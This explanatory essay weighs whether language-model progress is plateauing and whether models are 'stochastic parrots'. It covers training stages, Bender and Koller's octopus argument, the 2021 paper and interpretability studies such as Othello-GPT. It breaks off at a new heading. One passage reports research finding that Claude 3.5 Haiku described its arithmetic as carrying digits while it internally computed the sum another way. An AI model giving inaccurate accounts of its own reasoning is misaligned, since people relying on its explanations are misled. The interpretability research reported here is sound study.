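# Is AI progress reaching a ceiling, and are language models still "stochastic parrots"?

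## What exactly is being disputed?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. LLMs are the basis of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar systems, and people have raised two doubts about them for most of their short history. The first is that they only recombine the text they learned from. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave this doubt its lasting name in 2021, when they called such models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The second is that their progress is about to level off, or already has. People often voice the two together, as if the second followed from the first, and often add a third complaint, that AI does little for companies or the economy.

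### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers make a model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, they feed a neural network a vast body of text and have it predict each next token. The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. After "I really like", a model might give 25% to "the", 12% to "your", 10% to "chocolate" and tiny shares to many thousands of others (the figures are invented). If the text continues with "chocolate", the training procedure slightly changes the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, so that "chocolate" would have received a slightly higher probability. Pretraining repeats this small correction an enormous number of times.

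The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the same four words to explain how developers score the result. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average these values over the whole text. This average is the loss, and lower is better. A token to which the model gave 10% adds 2.30 to the sum before averaging, a token with 20% adds 1.61, and a token predicted with certainty adds nothing. Developers compute the loss on text they kept out of training, so that a model cannot do well by memorising it. Some write-ups instead give the exponential of the loss, called the perplexity. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, which is about as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

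This procedure doesn't refer to facts, grammar or arithmetic. A model learns them only to the extent that they help it predict the next token, but they often do help. For example, the surest way to predict the last line of a worked sum is to add correctly. Much of the dispute over parrots is about whether to stress that models learn only what helps prediction, or that facts, grammar and arithmetic often do help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), stresses the second point in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, and that most of the other techniques merely harness it.

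Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is not much use as an assistant until a second stage, post-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score sometimes reflects what human raters prefer, but for mathematics and code it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model this way, by giving an existing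 model many hard problems and, when it got one right, training it to do more of what it had just done. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote, RL on checkable answers rewards it for being correct, whether or not anybody ever wrote the solution down. People debating whether models are parrots often overlook this difference.

RL also produced the reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do only a little work if it answers at once. If it writes a thousand tokens of working first, it gets a thousand times as many steps. The computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training, is called inference compute. The *International AI Safety Report* compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning,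 lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer. The reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each clue, and chose the coffee bean.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers write the surrounding software, known as scaffolding or a harness, which passes the model's commands to the tools and the results back to the model. In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

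These stages can advance separately. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the technology writer Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, so the loss alone didn't show the rise in capability score from 127 for GPT-4o to 149 for o3. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (RL).

By December 2026, the resulting models have little in common with the chatbots of 2023. Within a year, models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, according to Stanford figures reported by Fast Company Middle East. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still listed independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, but its evidence stops before December 2025 and so covers older models. By November 2026,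 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review of public models for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that even measuring what the models can do was becoming harder.

### Three claims

The doubts about language models come apart into three claims:

- Kind: language models only recombine the text they were trained on, with no grasp of what it is about.
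- Trajectory: their capabilities are levelling off, or soon will.
- Effect: whatever the models can do, the gains do not reach work and the economy.

Different evidence bears on each claim. For the claim about kind, researchers look inside the models or ask whether they have produced anything that did not already exist in some form. The claim about trajectory needs measurements repeated over time. It gained support in 2025, when many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 a disappointment and Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, asked whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". The claim about effect depends on company accounts and productivity statistics, and it now has prominent defenders. According to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026), the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global wrote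 in October 2026 that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside the technology sector. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even inside the AI companies, real work lags far behind what test-based forecasts would suggest.

Even if language models lack understanding, it doesn't follow that their progress will reach a ceiling. Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of machine learning, admits to having once made this inference. In 2021 Carlini was fairly certain that training on next-token prediction would not give a model an internal picture of the world, and concluded that models would never get beyond simple statistical prediction. They have since far exceeded every limit Carlini would have set. The inference depended on the assumption that good performance requires understanding. Chess is a counterexample, because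 the strongest program, Stockfish, beats every human alive and nobody asks whether it understands the game.

So a system that only recombines text could go on improving. It could have more text to draw on, try more combinations before it answers, and learn through RL which combinations tend to pass a check. It also wouldn't soon run out of material. Carlini observes that a good deal of new research, including some of Carlini's own, consists of applying a technique from one field in another. If "recombining" includes that sort of work, the claim that language models only recombine text may be true but rule out very little, so anyone who makes it has to say what a recombiner could *not* do.

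Conversely, a system that understood its subject could equally stall because the money, chips or data ran out. Carlini draws a comparison with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. Within about five more years it had fallen by half, and it never recovered. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, but five decades later nobody had done it again, even though engineers still understood how rockets work.

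How fast AI improves and how much effect it has are also separate questions. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an assessment by an expert panel every five years. The 2026 panel found no sign of AI in macroeconomic data or in company returns and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. The same panel called the pace of development over the past five years unprecedented, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Both findings can be true, because new technology can take years to change how firms work. The reverse is also possible. In the plateau that Carlini imagines, models stop getting much better but companies go on building them into products for years, so the effect keeps growing.

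The three claims are logically independent, but evidence about one can bear on the others. If a model proves a new theorem, that is evidence against strong versions of the claim about kind, and also evidence about trajectory. Still, someone can give up one claim and keep the other two, though much public argument assumes otherwise.

### Four meanings of "ceiling"

The claim about trajectory has an ambiguity of its own, because people use "ceiling" (or "plateau", or "wall") for at least four different things.

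The strictest kind of ceiling is a hard limit, a level that the method cannot pass however much anyone spends on it. Carlini's illustration is a traveller who tries to reach the Moon by building taller towers, and then by hot air balloon. Each attempt gets higher than the last, but known physical laws rule out both. Nobody has found such a law for language models, though that does not prove that no limit exists. People have instead proposed specific limits that models supposedly could not pass, and several of these have not held up. One was that a fixed amount of computation per token rules out long chains of reasoning. This is correct for a single token, but reasoning models get round it by writing many tokens. In 2025 Carlini still expected that something fundamental would eventually get in the way, but admitted to having no idea what.

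A second meaning is diminishing returns to one input, such as the quantity of training text, while increasing other inputs still improves the models. The AI100 panel means this when it warns that scaling, or building models with ever more data and computation, is running into constraints on both. The panel also concluded that the frontier is moving towards reasoning and inference compute, and that if the present pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. That conclusion is easy to miss in the headline of Constantin's article, that scaling "is running out of road", which is easy to read as a forecast of stagnation. In April, another Stanford publication, the AI Index, had described a field "hitting breakthrough capabilities", as Lynch (2026) put it in *Inside the AI Index*. This is compatible with the panel's warning, which concerns the resources used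 to build models rather than their capabilities.

A slowdown can also be temporary. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but made a large leap from there to GPT-6.2. While pretraining changed little, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

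These figures call for caution because the test text was small and consisted only of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. They also do not refute the AI100 panel on data, since better training methods can lower the loss without any new text. Still, they are a reason to reconsider the pessimism of 2025. In March of that year, Carlini took GPT-4.5 as an early sign that spending ten times as much might now buy only a slightly better model. That was a reasonable description of pretraining at the time, but it is impossible to tell during a pause whether progress has stopped permanently.

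The last meaning concerns users more than models. Capabilities may keep rising beyond what most people need. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a parable about Boeing in the 1960s. Aircraft had been getting faster and larger for years, many people assumed this would continue, and Boeing prioritized a supersonic airliner over the 747. Airliners today fly at about the speed of the first 747s. Concorde showed that faster ones were technically possible, but too few passengers would pay for the speed. Fast Company Middle East applies the idea to AI and describes a "good enough" era, in which cheaper models slightly behind the best could meet the needs of everyone except power users.

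Some evidence about customer behavior points the other way. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* that the half-life of an AI model on Vercel, a platform for building and running web applications, is about six weeks, and that most AI traffic there goes to models less than two months old. These customers behave as if older models were not good enough, but they are software developers and probably among the most demanding users. Someone who mainly wants help with letters and recipes may well have stopped noticing the difference between successive models.

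## What did the stochastic parrot paper argue, and what do its authors say now?

The argument that language models handle words without grasping their meaning predates the stochastic parrot paper. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made it in July 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a position paper for their own field. At the time, Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and similar models were setting records on language tests, and academic papers and newspapers had begun to write that the models "understood" text. Bender and Koller (2020) object to that word on principle. They argue that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning, and that more text would not help.

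### The octopus and the argument behind it

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict how B will answer A. It has never seen the things they write about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

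The octopus handles small talk well, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It has noticed only that they appear in the same sort of message as "mango" and "nail", and that B often answered such messages with praise, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Nothing in B's old messages helps with this, so the octopus fails.

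The argument that the story illustrates runs as follows:

1. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. M is a set of pairs (e, i), each matching an expression with something a speaker can use it to get across. For "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. To understand e is to work out i from it.
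3. The training data of a language model contain expressions but no intents. By "language model" Bender and Koller mean any system trained *only* to predict strings of text.
4. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to show which intents belong to them.
5. Therefore a language model cannot learn M.

They say conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses, must also connect to the world. Otherwise, nobody could test whether a sentence is true.

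The first two steps are definitions, and the third was an accurate description of GPT-2, so the argument depends on the fourth. Bender and Koller support it with a second thought experiment. In it, somebody trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what any program does when it runs, and then asks it to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that this test is "ridiculous" and unfair, but say that this is the point, because it draws attention to what the training data lack. They also cite research finding that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a short time with a speaker but not from recordings. This research is weaker support because it shows how children learn, and a child watching television is not much like a network that reads more text than a person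 could in thousands of lifetimes.

The most common objection to the fourth step is that people write about real things, so the patterns in their writing depend partly on how those things are. A good enough predictor might infer what produced the patterns, as it might learn addition from worked sums. Bender and Koller partly agree, conceding that what the octopus has learned *is* a reflection of the speakers' intents. But they reply that a reflection of an intent is not the intent itself, and that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus without understanding would need to memorise infinitely many replies.

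That reply assumes that memorising is the only alternative to understanding, but Bender and Koller let the octopus generalise from one word to similar ones. Their point about reference is harder to answer. An octopus might work out from the messages that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and fly well, and might give excellent advice about catapults, but it still could not pick out a coconut from a tray of fruit. We could say that this octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, or that it knows most of the meaning but lacks one part. The choice depends on how we define meaning, and no further fact about the octopus would settle it.

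Bender and Koller also state the limits of their argument. They say a model could learn some meaning from training data that pair text with photographs, or with signs of whether a listener understood. They also discuss the objection that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which record what output a program should give for a certain input, and grant that a learner able to recognise and interpret these tests could conceivably learn what Java means. These exceptions seemed minor in 2020, but developers have since built much of their training on them.

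### What the 2021 paper added

In March 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose subtitle asks whether language models can be too big. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters, over 4,000 times as many, and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

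Most of the paper is about the problems this growth causes. It begins with environmental damage and financial cost, which fall hardest on the marginalised communities least likely to benefit from the models. People often cite the paper for the carbon footprint of AI, but Bender has said on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that others did the underlying research, and that the paper only added a reminder about environmental racism.

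The paper's next concern is the training data. Text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints and contains a lot of abuse. When developers collect more text than they can document, they create what the paper calls "documentation debt." Nobody can tell which biases a model has absorbed because nobody knows what is in the dataset. A fixed body of text also preserves the attitudes of the time it was written, even after society's attitudes have changed.

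Bender and colleagues then address understanding. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot", meaning a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how likely they are to go together but "without any reference to meaning". They use this description mainly to explain a danger to readers. People tend to find meaning in any fluent text in a language they know, so they will take a model's output as something somebody meant, even when it repeats a slur or a falsehood. Because of the dangers and the environmental and financial costs, Bender and colleagues recommend weighing those costs first, collecting only as much data as one can document, checking before building a system whether it serves the people it will affect, and looking for lines of research that don't require ever larger models.

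The 2021 paper goes further than the octopus argument in one respect. It argues that a model's text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind, and that it could not be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio went through this passage line by line in October 2026 and noted an easy rebuttal, which is that much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with somebody. Salvaggio answers that the text preserves the outward form of sharing but not the intent behind it (Salvaggio, 2026).

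Even so, Salvaggio, who respects and broadly defends the paper, finds the denial of any model of the reader the hardest of the three to accept. Companies now adjust their models using the judgements of human raters, so an industry calibrates the text to an imagined reader. The denial of any model of the world can be challenged in a different way, because researchers can look inside the network for one.

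Google, where Gebru and Mitchell jointly led the ethical AI team, objected to the paper before it came out. In late 2020 the company asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked for an explanation and offered to resign if she didn't get one. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she has always said she was fired. Google dismissed Mitchell early in 2021, and the published paper lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

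### How a warning became a verdict

The affair made the paper famous, and its title became much better known than its recommendations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023. By then, most people who used it were judging what models can do. Many took it to mean that models repeat their training data, although the paper's definition is about recombining forms, which can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

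Careless reading doesn't explain all of this. When Bender summarised the paper for Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), a month before publication, her first point was that the models did not understand language or do everything people claimed, and her second was about the dangers. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges treats the work as two papers in one, accepting many of the ethical concerns in the first and calling the claim about meaning in the second irrelevant or wrong in every detail. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, is more sympathetic. It argues that the paper made a reasonable case about the models of its day, but that the public remembers about five words of any argument, and these five kept circulating after evidence had refuted several of the claims people used them for.

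Bender has sometimes also used the phrase to judge what models can do. *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, an account of a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in the student newspaper The Student Life, quotes Bender telling the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that they might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. Unlike the toy's answers, a language model's answers depend on the question, and on many sets of hard problems nearly all of them are now right. So if "by chance" means no better than random, the statement is false. Bender may have meant the weaker claim that the same process produces right and wrong answers, and that nothing in it aims at truth. That is a fair description of pretraining, but not of reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

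The journalist Kelsey Piper makes this reply more generally. Piper argues that people who call models stochastic parrots, or mere next-token predictors, are describing only pretraining and leaving out the later training that gets models to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers.

Bender and Koller's own argument gives Piper a good deal of support, because it covers systems trained only to predict strings, and no leading chatbot of 2026 is trained that way. Developers now also train models on images paired with text and on code that a computer runs and checks. Bender and Koller agreed that a model might learn some meaning from either kind of data. But where the reward comes from human raters, a model learns to write what raters approve of, and people can approve of a confident mistake. So the later training supports Piper's reply to the parrot charge more strongly for mathematics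 and programming than for advice about somebody's marriage.

### What the authors say in 2026

Mitchell and Bender both returned to the phrase in 2026. Mitchell's March post is titled *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. According to a postscript to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell distinguishes language models from "AI systems" and says that the latter are not stochastic parrots. Mitchell also defends the phrase as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps", the temptation to treat software as a person. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts that concern but doubts that it was the purpose of the phrase in 2021, because the passage about misleading fluency comes in the paragraph after the definition.

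"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) supports Mitchell on the first point. It defined a language model as a system trained on string prediction and never said that everything sold as AI was a parrot. However, this distinction greatly narrows the criticism, because hardly anyone outside the laboratories uses a bare language model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine a model with further training, web search and other tools. Most people have used the phrase to say that ChatGPT is a stochastic parrot, which would be a claim that Mitchell does not make.

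Bender published a post in May, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, and gave an interview to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June. Bender had already explained that January why it makes little sense to ask what "AI" is or isn't. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not name a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. On this view, "AI understands" and "AI is a parrot" are both flawed because "AI" does not refer to anything definite.

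Bender still maintains the claim about readers. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, also from January 2026, Bender and co-author Nanna Inie write that chatbots put out text for which nobody is accountable. The chat window and the pronoun "I" create the illusion of a partner in conversation, and the reader's habit of making sense of language completes it. They compare a chatbot to a child's plush toy, which can only be an imaginary friend. The reader is in the same position as A, who made sense of the octopus's messages, except that the text now comes from a company's product.

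Another of Bender's objections applies to Altman's joke that people are parrots too. In the February lecture slides *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) lists the "computational metaphor", the habit of describing minds as computers and computers as minds, first among the ways AI research and sales dehumanise people. Bender does not seem to have softened on the models' ability or usefulness either. The articles Bender lists in *Media* include two written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. One, in Italian from March 2026, is about why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so. The other, in Japanese from December 2025, is an article whose headline is a prediction that productivity gains from AI will prove an illusion. Editors often write headlines, but these two attach Bender's name to a claim about what kind of thing the models are and a claim about their effects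 at the same time.

Gebru still emphasises the harms of language models. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces a November interview in which Gebru explains what language models are and describes the environmental damage from data centres, which she considers not really necessary.

Salvaggio now uses "stochastic flocks" instead of "stochastic parrots" when discussing agents, partly for tactical reasons. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio describes an exchange with Bender on Bluesky and complains that anyone who says "stochastic parrots" hears from a hundred "AI bros" that models don't work that way. Salvaggio says this isn't worth the trouble when other metaphors are available.

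There is also a technical case for a new image. An agent combines the outputs of many model calls with results that no model wrote, such as those from a browser or a compiler. Salvaggio doubts that such connections change anything about meaning. A model with access to live railway data can correctly report that a train has left, but it receives that information as text and responds with more text. This view is reasonable for the train example but less convincing for programming. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and an agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the result observes exactly that. By their definition, the agent has access to the code's meaning as well as its form.

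### Which parts could performance refute?

Some of the original claims were predictions, and a few have already failed. In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Its answers included seven, six and ten, and they concluded that such sums were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". GPT-3, also trained purely on text prediction, appeared the same year. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 essay on the debate, recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of the paper's prompts. It got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave sensible advice on using sticks to fend off a bear, whereas GPT-2 had suggested strapping the sticks to one's chest and running away.

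In the conference's online chat, Bender responded that it had never really mattered whether the octopus could fool A, and that the story was there to show what was missing from a model's input. This is a fair reading of the thought experiment, but Bender and Koller had also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and Koller repeated in the chat that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose it. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Searle *assumed* that the answers were perfect and denied that there was any understanding behind them. A model's performance can therefore count against Bender and Koller's prediction, but not against Searle's argument. People who defend the parrot view after each new success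 have often switched from the prediction to Searle's position without saying so.

Even the prediction is difficult to refute outright, because it is only that the system would fail *some* test, and a system that has passed a thousand tests could still fail another. *To Dissect an Octopus* gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of questions about pronouns that were supposed to require common sense. In 2015 somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. Morgenstern answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". Systems later scored over 90%, and researchers found flaws that made the questions easier than intended, which seemed to support Morgenstern's answer.

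Bender and Koller similarly wrote that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages ever translated as well as the best systems, the lesson might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. It can be reasonable to conclude once or twice that a task did not require understanding after all. But someone who concludes this every time a model succeeds is no longer making a claim about what models can do, and so has no grounds for predicting that they will fail at the next task or stop improving. When Bender and Koller warned that their field might be climbing the wrong hill, they meant that rising scores might not lead to human-like understanding. They did not predict that the scores would stop rising.

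No test score can refute the definition of meaning as a link to communicative intent, because a model could prove theorems and still intend nothing by them. Most of the 2021 paper's arguments don't depend on scores either. Improving a model's answers doesn't reduce its electricity use, make its training data easier to inspect, or make anyone accountable for its text. The warning about readers matters more as models improve, because a reader who has seen a hundred correct answers is less likely to check the next one.

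The claim that a model's text has no grounding in "any model of the world" is empirical, not a matter of definition. Experimenters can test it by examining whether anything inside the network tracks the state of the things its text is about. High scores are only indirect evidence against the claim, since a system might reach them through shortcuts. Bender and Koller cite a case in which BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, until researchers added copies of the examples with one part negated. The words that had hinted at the right answer then appeared equally often with either answer, and BERT's score fell to chance.

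## What do studies of models' inner workings show?

Researchers must decide what would count as a model of the world before they can test whether a language model contains one. As the language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Some of these numbers will correlate with what the text describes simply because the words do, so a correlation is weak evidence of a world model.

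A stricter standard requires that the model's activations represent what the text describes, such as the position of the pieces in a game, and that the network use this representation. Researchers can test for use by altering the representation while leaving the text unchanged. If the output changes to match the altered representation, the network is relying on more than patterns among words.

### A game learned from lists of moves

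The standard example is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs across the board, but a written list of moves gives only the squares where discs were placed.

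Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc (the four central squares start full). It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal moves, without being given the rules or the fact that the squares form a grid.

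Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new copy on the rest. Its error rate was only 0.02% on games it had not seen, so memorisation could not explain the results.

To look for the board inside the network, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict some fact from the network's activations alone. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got at least 20% of squares wrong. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong on an untrained copy of the network, whose activations also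 preserve some information about the moves. This suggests that the probe's low error on the trained network didn't come just from the probe computing the board from a record of the moves.

They then edited the board. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on square E6. The experimenters nudge the activations, in repeated small steps, until it reports a black one:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

x is the activations, p(x) is the probe's reading of them, and B′ is the board the experimenters want. L measures how far the reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. The process is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the activations change. The experimenters had to repeat the edit in successive layers, because the network otherwise tended to restore the original colour from what it had stored about earlier moves.

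Finally, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, so no training game could have contained them. For those boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

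Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works after all if it classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. The network stores each disc relative to the player about to move, so the label for a black disc changes every turn. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

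*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) bears more directly on Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests. That concession covered only systems that developers had equipped to interpret the tests, and Jin and Rinard gave their network no such help. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The examples never showed the grid partway through a run, and they trained the network only to predict the next token.

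After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications. Probes could also partly recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle at each step, with a combined accuracy of 63% to 82% depending on the power of the probe. Again, the network might have kept only a list of commands, which the probe learned to carry out. Jin and Rinard tested this by reassigning the commands, so that "turn right" meant "move", for example. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to recover this from the original activations. If the network had kept only a list of commands, the new probes should have been as accurate as the old ones, but their accuracy for the robot's current state was 6 to 12 percentage points lower.

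This is good evidence that the network represented something about the robot, but it is weaker than the evidence from Othello. The new probes still did fairly well, so a capable probe can evidently learn a good deal on its own. Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the commands that the probes had to learn, which tests whether the representation exists but not whether the network uses it. They did not edit the representation and watch the output change, though people sometimes cite the study as if they had.

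### Inside a commercial model

Othello-GPT is tiny by commercial standards and was trained only on Othello games. It disproves the claim that next-token prediction cannot produce a world model, but it doesn't show how much of the world a chatbot represents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024.

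Single neurons in such a network are hard to interpret because they usually respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore built a replacement model with 30 million "features". Many of these correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, and most stay inactive on any given text. For a given prompt, the team traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Haiku works. The team tested it by suppressing or boosting the features in Haiku itself.

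One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as the edited Othello board. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so Haiku was both working out the answer through Texas and recalling it directly.

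Haiku appears to plan rhymes before it writes a line. The team had expected it to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the team suppressed these features, Haiku wrote a differently structured line that ended in "habit".

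The team then took 25 other poems and injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases Haiku ended its line with the injected word, usually after a sensible lead-up. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, the same sort of edit had an effect only at the line break.

Haiku added 36 and 59 by following two paths in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used a memorised table for single digits, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

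Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model is trained. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but it learns to do sums through whatever adjustments to its weights improve its predictions. The parrot description therefore fits Haiku's explanation better than its arithmetic. It also follows that a chatbot's account of how it works is not reliable evidence of how it actually works.

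Haiku also applied its memorised addition table to a sum that was not written out. The "6 plus 9" feature became active in a scientific bibliography, just before Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in a "9 plus 9" feature, Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

The study has considerable limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples chosen from those successes. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems, perhaps because Haiku didn't always plan or because their tools missed the planning. Haiku's weights are also private, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work.

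### Do other models plan their rhymes?

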